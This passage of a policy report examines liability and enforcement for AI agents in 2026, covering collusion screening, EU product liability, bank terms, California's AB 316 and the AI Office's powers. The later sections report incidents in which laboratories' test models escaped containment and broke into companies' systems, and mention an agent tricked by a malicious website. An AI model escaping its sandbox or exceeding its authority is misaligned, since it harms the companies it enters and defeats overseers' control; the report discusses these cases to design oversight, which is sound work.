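Authorities can also search market data for suspicious patterns, and the CMA says it already screens for algorithmic collusion. Its 2021 paper *Algorithms* concluded that outsiders can identify potentially problematic systems without access to the code, but that regulators need to audit a system to fully understand whether it breaks the law.

Prices alone are weak evidence of whether sellers are colluding. If the umbrellas cost the suppliers €6.13 each instead of €4, even competing sellers would charge €7.70. A forecast of rain could make both agents raise their prices within the same minute, and the increase may be useful because it leaves some umbrellas for the people who need them most. An authority would have to know the suppliers' costs and stock, then check whether prices fell again once the warehouses were full.

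The German petrol study suggests a better screen would compare markets where one seller adopted an agent with markets where all of them did. An authority would need to know which sellers use which agent and when they started. Companies don't have to publish this, so the authority would have to demand it or infer it from prices, as the researchers did.

If screening led to a market investigation, the authority would still have to choose a remedy. It could limit how often agents change their prices or how much of their rivals' price history they use. It could also hide the suppliers' current prices from each other's agents, but that would hide them from shoppers too, including the retailer's purchasing agent, which needs to compare prices to find the cheaper umbrella.

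## Who pays when several agents together cause a loss?

When an agent makes a bad purchase, the business that used it usually bears the loss. An injured person has a much better chance of compensation, particularly in the EU, where new product liability rules for software are due to apply from 9 December 2026. The hardest cases are those in which several agents together cause a loss but none of them malfunctions, because most liability law requires a fault or a defect.

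### The surplus umbrellas

The 400 surplus umbrellas added €1,360 to the retailer's bill, though a court might put the loss lower because the retailer can still sell them.

The retailer has little chance of recovering its loss from the supplier. The contract probably binds the retailer, and suppliers may lawfully offer discounts on larger orders, so the retailer would need evidence that the sales agent misled the purchasing agent.

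A claim against the software firm depends on what the firm promised. If it advertised an agent that never orders more than the shops need, the retailer has a good argument. If it promised only that the agent would respect price limits, it kept that promise. The contract may also cap the firm's liability at, say, the past year's fees, which would limit the retailer to €600 if it paid €50 a month. English and German courts can reject unfair caps in a business's standard terms, but the retailer must first prove that the firm broke a promise.

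The retailer normally has no contract with the laboratory, so it would have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. English and German law rarely allow compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. French law allows it more often, but the retailer would still have to prove that the laboratory did something wrong. In any of these countries, suing over €1,360 would probably cost the retailer more than it could recover. If 1,000 retailers had each lost that amount, a joint claim for €1.36 million might be worth bringing.

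### What banks' terms add

An interview in American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* raises the question of whether the customer, the merchant or the bank pays when an agent buys the wrong product. Whoever pays, the customer usually calls the bank first.

Large US banks have begun to address this question in their terms of use. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, customers are responsible for an agent's errors, including when it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The bank adds that the terms do not reduce its legal obligations to clients. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. The same day, chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want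 rogue agents’*, 2026).

Wells Fargo followed on 24 November. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank's new terms treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Read literally, that would include a payment made by an agent that a malicious website had tricked. Several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*).

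The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if they report a stolen card promptly, and a bank's terms cannot take that protection away. But a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents large US banks, argues that the limit may therefore not apply when agents are involved. It is unclear whether an agent, or the company that runs it, is a "person" in this sense. The Act protects only consumers, so the retailer could not use it.

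The banks also have a practical reason for such terms. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed what an agent did in an account. If the customer is responsible for everything, the bank doesn't have to find out, but it also has less incentive to build a connection that would let it tell.

### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will soon replace the EU's 1985 law on injuries caused by products. Software counts as a product under the new directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, but the injured person must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them.

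A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. According to the EU preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A software firm therefore cannot escape liability by blaming a note in its agent's memory or a type of sales agent it should have expected its own agent to meet.

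Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from software they still control, for example because they can update it.

The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
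- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

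The defendant can rebut each presumption. According to the preamble, claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. A product that lacks the logging function required by law also counts as breaking safety rules, which will matter for high-risk agents from December 2027.

When several companies' agents are involved, the Directive's disclosure rules may not cover all the evidence. A defendant must hand over the evidence it has, but the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Someone who sues only the software firm might therefore get the purchasing agent's log but not the sales agent's. Suing both companies would avoid this, if the claimant has enough evidence for a plausible claim against each.

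The new rules cover products first supplied after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. An older agent may come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, including through continuous learning, because the preamble treats such a modification as a new supply.

Each country also has to pass its own law. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

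### An unsafe spring

Suppose the retailer also assembles golf umbrellas and sells them under its own name. Its purchasing agent asks for springs of a certain length and width. The supplier's sales agent offers a cheaper spring of that size, and the purchasing agent accepts. Neither agent mentions force, and the new spring is much stronger than the old one. An umbrella shoots open and injures a customer's eye.

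| Company | Customer's claim under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Retailer | Strong, because it is the umbrella's manufacturer |
| Spring's manufacturer | Weak, if the spring was sound and accurately described |
| Supplier | Weak, if it only passed on a sound spring |
| Software firm | Possible, if the purchasing agent was itself defective |
| Provider of the sales agent | Possible, if the sales agent was itself defective |
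| Laboratory | Weaker, since a defect in the model must have made the agent defective |

It would make sense for the customer to sue the retailer, because an umbrella that opens with dangerous force is plainly defective, and nobody needs to examine the agents to show that. If the retailer had only resold finished umbrellas, it would be a distributor. The customer could then claim from it under the Directive only if the customer could not identify a liable company in the EU and the retailer failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A retailer whose agent keeps no record of where it bought the stock could therefore have to pay for a defect that someone else caused.

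The agents matter more once the retailer tries to recover the money. It would have to show that the software firm's agent lacked the safety that people may expect. That is plausible if the firm marketed the agent for buying machine parts, and less so if it sold the agent for ordering stationery. The firm might reply that its agent only supplied information, which the preamble excludes. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful advice about a horseradish treatment did not make a newspaper a defective product. But the purchasing agent placed the order, which goes beyond giving advice.

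The software firm is probably not liable for defects in the sales agent. A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it connects to its product or agrees to have connected, but under the preamble, merely making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. However, the firm cannot reduce what it owes the customer by pointing out that another company's agent contributed to the injury.

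The laboratory also has a defence because a component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. As part of that design, the software firm decided which questions its agent must ask before ordering a part.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work; and loss of data that they do not use for work. Someone whose personal agent deletes their only copies of family photos may have a claim for the cost of recovering them, but they have no claim under the Directive if the agent sends €5,000 to the wrong account. Januschewsky notes that the Directive abolishes the old €500 threshold for property damage, which will help with smaller losses.

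The preamble expressly excludes liability for purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination alone. So the Directive would not help applicants the hiring agent unfairly rejected, or the retailer with its surplus umbrellas.

During tests in 2026, laboratories' agents entered the systems of companies. Those companies could not claim either, because they are not natural persons. Individuals might face a different obstacle. Soares quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who points out that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" is enough or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent it. The preamble describes a case in which another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process, which fits theft better than an agent that got out by itself. But a laboratory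 could also argue that it had never put the test model on the market or into service.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. Because the directive relied on national law, it could have helped people claim for financial losses and discrimination in countries that compensate for them.

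The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

The agent incidents of 2026 reopened the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. Jahangir also interviewed Benifei about the case for a new European approach. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

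Reviving the old proposal would not get the retailer its €1,360 back. The proposal would have made fault easier to prove, but it would not have created liability without fault, and its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems. A new proposal written for agents would need to let claimants obtain logs from every company whose agent took part, whatever the agent's risk class.

### California's AB 316

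California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This bar could apply to the laboratory, the software firm and the retailer in the same case.

The claimant must still prove every element of the claim. For negligence, this means proving that the defendant owed a duty of care, was careless, and caused the harm through that carelessness. California courts also usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. Defendants may dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault.

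If the umbrella order had happened in California, the software firm could not have argued that the agent chose 2,000 umbrellas by itself. It could still have argued that the retailer set no quantity limit and that nobody could have foreseen the supplier's offer. Courts will have to separate the forbidden argument that an agent acted autonomously from the permitted argument that the defendant could not have foreseen what the agent did, even though both can rest on the same facts.

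### Who should pay when no agent malfunctioned?

The agents that caused the surplus umbrellas, the unsafe spring and the September umbrella shortage all worked as their makers designed them to. These three cases are a useful test of the main theories of liability.

Under **negligence**, a company can be at fault even if its software works perfectly. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose the software firm has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of wasting €1,360 on surplus stock. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × €1,360 = €13,600 a year. If showing managers the stock level next to the price would cost €5,000 a year and prevent these losses, the firm was careless to leave it out. This test can't resolve the shortage case. If one retailer had limited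 its own reservations, the other 49 agents would still have emptied the market, so its precaution would have prevented almost nothing.

**Employer-style liability** would make a company answer for its agent as it does for its staff. Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. Legal scholars such as Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis have explored this analogy for AI. An injured person would not have to find out which engineer or manager made the mistake. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would need a standard for judging the agent, perhaps that of a careful human buyer. Such a buyer would have asked how strong the spring was, so the retailer would be liable for the injury. The same buyer might well have accepted 2,000 umbrellas at €5.80. The theory protects outsiders, so the retailer could not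 use it to recover its own losses from its agent's mistakes.

Under full **strict liability**, the injured person would have to prove only that the agent caused the harm, whereas the Product Liability Directive also requires a defect. Strict liability is a good rule for the spring case, since the customer could not have prevented the injury and the companies can spread the cost through their prices. It would be a bad rule for the umbrella case, because the software firm would have to cover the loss from every disappointing purchase and retailers would have less reason to set quantity limits.

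**Shared liability** determines how companies divide the damages. Suppose the customer's damages are €40,000, and a court assigns 50% of the liability to the retailer, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the sales agent's provider. Under the Directive, the companies are jointly liable, so the customer can collect the full amount from the retailer, which then claims €20,000 from the others. If the sales agent's provider is bankrupt, the customer still receives €40,000, and the other two companies cover the provider's €8,000. If each company owed only its own share, the bankruptcy would leave the customer with €32,000. Joint liability is fairer here because it was the companies, not the customer, that chose to trade through agents.

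For the umbrella shortage, a court could borrow from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which California's Supreme Court allowed a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken to sue several manufacturers for damages in proportion to their market shares, although she could not prove which one had made the pills. Under a similar rule, a retailer whose agent made 4% of the reservations would pay 4% of the small shops' losses. But the manufacturers had allegedly all sold the same dangerous drug, while reserving umbrellas is lawful, and a retailer's share of the reservations is not by itself a reason to make it pay. The marketplace could more easily charge a small fee for each reservation, which would discourage unnecessary ones without a lawsuit.

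### Compulsory insurance

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. Operators would have paid up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The Commission did not adopt this model.

Compulsory insurance ensures that a liable company can pay, as it does for drivers, but it doesn't make the company liable. If no one is legally responsible for the surplus umbrellas, the software firm's liability policy pays nothing. The retailer could instead insure itself against its own agent's mistakes, and the insurer could require a quantity limit. When money is lost without a malfunction, this kind of policy is probably more useful than any of the theories above.

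Insurers face a problem if many agents run on the same model, because the agents may all fail at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing €10,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, nearly always between 70 and 130, and a premium of €100 per business covers the average cost of €1 million. If all the agents fail together once in a century, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has to pay €100 million in a single year. A small insurer could not survive that, so if the law requires companies to have insurance, they might be unable to buy it.

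The Directive requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available. It also allows countries to set up compensation schemes for people who are injured by a defective product but have no one to claim from. Such schemes would not cover the retailer's financial loss.

### How many agents are there?

Some of these rules require a court to count agents. *How to Count AIs*, a law review article by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, addresses liability and "individuation", or deciding where one agent ends and another begins. Suppose an insurance policy pays up to €1 million per agent, and an orchestrator with 20 subagents causes a large loss. The limit could be €1 million or €21 million, depending on whether the subagents count separately.

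Copies cause a similar difficulty under the Product Liability Directive. According to its preamble, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. That inference may be wrong for two copies of the purchasing agent, even though they seem to belong to the same series. If one copy accepted the wrong spring because of a note in its memory, the other may be safe.

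For most claims, it is enough to know which company is responsible for each action, and a verifiable agent identifier could show that. If agents themselves can owe money, it also becomes necessary to know how many agents there are. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Critics objected that manufacturers could use this to avoid liability. If each agent had to pay from its own account of €1,000, a company could divide its work among more agents to reduce the amount a victim could recover.

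## What can regulators do to stop an agent or punish a company?

In the EU, regulators can order a company to change or withdraw an AI system or model, and can fine the company a share of its worldwide turnover. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early December, the only step it had publicly taken was to ask companies for information. Lawyers disagree about whether the office can act when a model causes harm before release, as happened in the testing incidents of 2026.

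### Who enforces the AI Act against an agent

The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems. The July 2026 amendments widened an exception to national enforcement. Only the AI Office can enforce the Act against a system's provider if one company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, or if the system is built into a very large online platform or search engine.

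A national authority supervises the purchasing agent because the software firm built it on another company's model. The AI Office supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT agent because OpenAI made both the agent and its model. If the company that made the purchasing agent's model bought the software firm, the AI Office would supervise that agent too, even though the agent itself had not changed. National authorities still supervise some systems when one company made both the model and the system, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts.

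Deployers outside the provider's group also stay under national supervision. If the retailer bought a hiring agent directly from the laboratory, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory and a national authority would supervise the retailer.

An incident among agents from several companies can involve all of these bodies at once. Suppose some applicants for the warehouse jobs use a personal agent that a second laboratory built on its own model. The personal agent abbreviates the names of foreign employers, so another firm's reference checker can't find those employers, and the hiring agent ranks these applicants last.

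| What someone has to examine | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The software firm's hiring agent | National authority |
| The first laboratory's model inside it | AI Office |
| The other firm's reference checker | National authority, perhaps in another country |
| The second laboratory's personal agent and its model | AI Office |
| The retailer's use of the hiring agent | National authority |

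A data-protection authority and an equality body might also investigate, and the amended Act lets the equality body obtain documents from the market surveillance authority. A national authority that suspects the personal agent is at fault has to ask the AI Office to act, and the Office can take four months to say whether it will. Article 74 allows joint investigations, but only of categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in several countries. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing authority in this way could delay intervention. The division also leaves nobody responsible for explaining how the three agents produced the result together.

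### What the AI Office can order

Against the provider of a general-purpose model, the AI Office can take these steps:

- demand information by a deadline (Article 91)
- evaluate the model, and demand access to it for that purpose (Article 92)
- require safeguards, if an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk (Article 93)
- have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93)

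The European Commission's *Article 93* page uses the word "request" for the last two, but a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For a laboratory with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

The AI Office has stronger powers over an agent whose maker also built the model. Under the new Article 75a, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. They can also make a company's promises legally binding. If the company doesn't cooperate, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could owe up to €500,000 for each day it refused. The rules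 on models contain no such inspections or daily penalties.

Officials can enter only premises in the EU, and several of the largest AI laboratories have their headquarters in the United States. Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the AI Office can use its new powers over agents mainly to enforce the AI Act's bans and transparency rules.

National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They can give the provider up to 15 working days to comply. That may be fast enough for a hiring agent that discriminates. The umbrella shortage, however, was over by noon, and it endangered only the small shops' profits.

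### The AI Office's first four months

Model providers' duties began a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone, as Tech Policy Press notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission acted fairly soon after it gained those powers. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

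The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission's questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Soares adds that the Commission asked how companies protect their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. The Commission also pressed providers that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, a question that bears directly on agents.

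On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. According to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, they discussed incidents in which companies lost control of models, and whether people will still be able to monitor future models.

The AI Office then sent separate questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, Constantin reports in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc says formal investigations may follow.

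Risto Uuk says such requests are necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss has also criticised the enforcement so far. Four months is a short time to build a case that a court will uphold, and a company already risks a fine if it misleads the AI Office in its answers. But there is no public sign that the AI Office has restricted any model or agent, so it is unclear how well its stronger powers work.

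### Can it act before a model's release?

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. Some lawyers dispute this, but the Commission told Soares that systemic-risk duties cover a model's whole lifecycle.

The Commission's best argument that providers' duties begin during development is the wording of Article 55. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A duty to reduce the risks of development would achieve little if it began only after development ended.

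On the other side, Gianmarco Gori points out that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market. Article 3(63) supports this reading by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Withdrawal and recall also make little sense for a model that nobody can buy. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already argued that these research exceptions have limits, and that the Act often doesn't account for how AI researchers work.

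Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system. That describes a deliberate trial, so an accidental escape doesn't fit it well, even when the model reaches the real world by breaking into a company's servers.

Regulators' options depend largely on whether the company ever sells the model. If a model is already on sale when it escapes from a test, the exemption for testing before release shouldn't help its provider. If the company releases the model later, the AI Office can ask how the risk assessment dealt with the escape. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned proceedings say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that its maker uses only internally.

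That last case is a serious gap, because an internal model can attack a hospital's computers just as a commercial one can. Other laws may not close it. EU rules on computer crime generally require intent, and the laboratory may have intended only to run a test. Data-protection law would apply only if the model reached personal data. Jahangir mentions that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models companies develop for internal use. A narrow amendment could end the research exemption once a model enters an outside system without permission. This would keep ordinary research exempt and spare the AI Office a long court case about what "development" means.

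### Penalties in the UK and the US

The largest percentage fine among the laws compared here comes from UK consumer law, which isn't specific to AI. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. For a company with a turnover of £1 billion, the maximum fine is £100 million, compared with £30 million at the EU's 3% rate. The CMA can fine the supplier of a shopping agent for misleading customers about what the agent will buy, and it doesn't have to classify the agent or its model to do so.

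The United States has no comparable federal law on AI. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. The commitments carry no fines. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would have to show that the promise misled consumers.

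*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a Senate bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that maximum rate, a company with a turnover of $10 billion would have to continue a single violation for 1,200 days before the penalty matched the EU's 3% of turnover.

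| Measure | Legal force | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain practices | Binding | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| UK consumer law | Binding | £300,000 or 10% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on developers of the largest models | $1 million per violation |
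| Senate bill on an AI Safety Board | Proposal | $250,000 per violation per day |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | None |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one normally applies. But under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI systems, small and medium-sized firms face the lower one. If the software firm has a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine over its hiring agent is €600,000 instead of €15 million.

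None of these penalties is specific to agents. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release from August, lists agents among the products that companies build with general-purpose models. It also says the rules for the most advanced models address AI that acts outside human control. The UK regulators' joint statement is about agents, but it only explains existing law.

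### Why an order may not stop an agent

Authorities depend heavily on what companies tell them. If the software firm wrongly concludes that its agent falls outside Annex III, it won't enter the agent in the EU database, and the authority may first learn about the agent from a complaint. Gardhouse and colleagues add that industry's role in writing the technical standards could weaken the limits on agents.

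The AI Office also has few people to check the answers it receives. Shortly before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is only slightly more than one per company that received questions in August, and far fewer than the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended. The July amendments promise the AI Office adequate resources but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise.

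Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a company can get around it by saying it has shut down the model in question and now uses a different one. Companies routinely replace the model behind an agent, and the customer may not notice. An order that names only the old model would then restrict nothing, though the new one might have the same fault. The AI Office should therefore also direct its orders at the company's practices, for example by requiring it to test every replacement model for the behaviour that caused the incident.

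Withdrawing a model can also stop more agents than necessary. If the AI Office withdrew the laboratory's model because of one dangerous behaviour, the purchasing agent, the hiring agent and perhaps a hospital's agents would all stop working, including those that had never shown that behaviour. If the laboratory had published the model for anyone to download, it could stop offering new copies but could not retrieve the existing ones.

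### Faster and narrower tools

**Embedded inspectors** would work inside the laboratories, as US bank examiners do in the largest banks. They could read test logs as they appeared instead of waiting for a company to answer written questions. Outsiders revealed two of OpenAI's 2026 incidents before the company did, and an inspector with access to the logs might have found them earlier. Two inspectors at each of ten laboratories would take 20 people, half of the AI Office's safety staff. Article 75a already lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors for the systems it supervises, so it could start by appointing a few. Inspectors would need to change companies regularly, since people who share an office for years may become reluctant to report each other.

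The AI Office could also form a team of five or six people who specialise in interactions between agents. At present, a model expert might examine the second laboratory's personal agent without seeing the reference checker's replies. The team could help national authorities match logs and rerun conversations between agents. It would cost little compared with the other proposals and would need no new law.

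Pandit suggests that regulators could require **limits on internet access** until a company has fixed a safety problem. This would suit the testing incidents well, because a laboratory could give its models a saved copy of the websites they need and block every other connection outside the model. Anthropic's models escaped because of a configuration error, so an inspector would have to check the connections as well as read the policy. For agents already in use, this would often amount to a ban, because a purchasing agent that can't reach suppliers can't buy anything. A list of permitted websites would do less damage. Under Article 93, the AI Office can require such safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk, which could take months.

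**Suspending an agent's credentials** would be much faster. The identifiers that Nugteren wants for tracing agents could also help to stop them. If a bank accepts payment requests only from agents with a valid credential, its software will refuse an agent's next request once the issuer cancels that credential. A regulator could suspend one copy of an agent, one version or all of a firm's agents, without stopping other agents that use the same model. The AI Act doesn't expressly give any authority this power, although an order to correct a system might include it.

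A mistaken suspension could leave a hospital unable to order medicine, so the power would need safeguards. For example, an emergency suspension could expire after 72 hours unless the regulator justified it in writing, and the company could ask a court to lift it sooner. The agent would also need a way to finish or cancel deals it had already made. Suspension would achieve little on ordinary websites because they let visitors in without a credential.

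**Licensing** would require a company to get permission before selling an agent. Regulators would not have to discover dangerous products after release, but thousands of firms may sell agents, and some change them every week. Approving every version would overwhelm any regulator and favour large companies that can afford to wait.

Licensing companies would be more practical, with licences required only for activities such as moving customers' money or developing the most advanced models. Financial regulators already work this way. The FCA, for example, authorises a firm rather than each version of its software. A licence could also cover internal testing, which would settle the dispute over unreleased models, and a laboratory could not escape the licence's conditions by retiring one model and releasing another. Regulators would hesitate to revoke a licence that thousands of businesses depended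 on, so they would also need milder penalties, such as a temporary ban on taking new customers.
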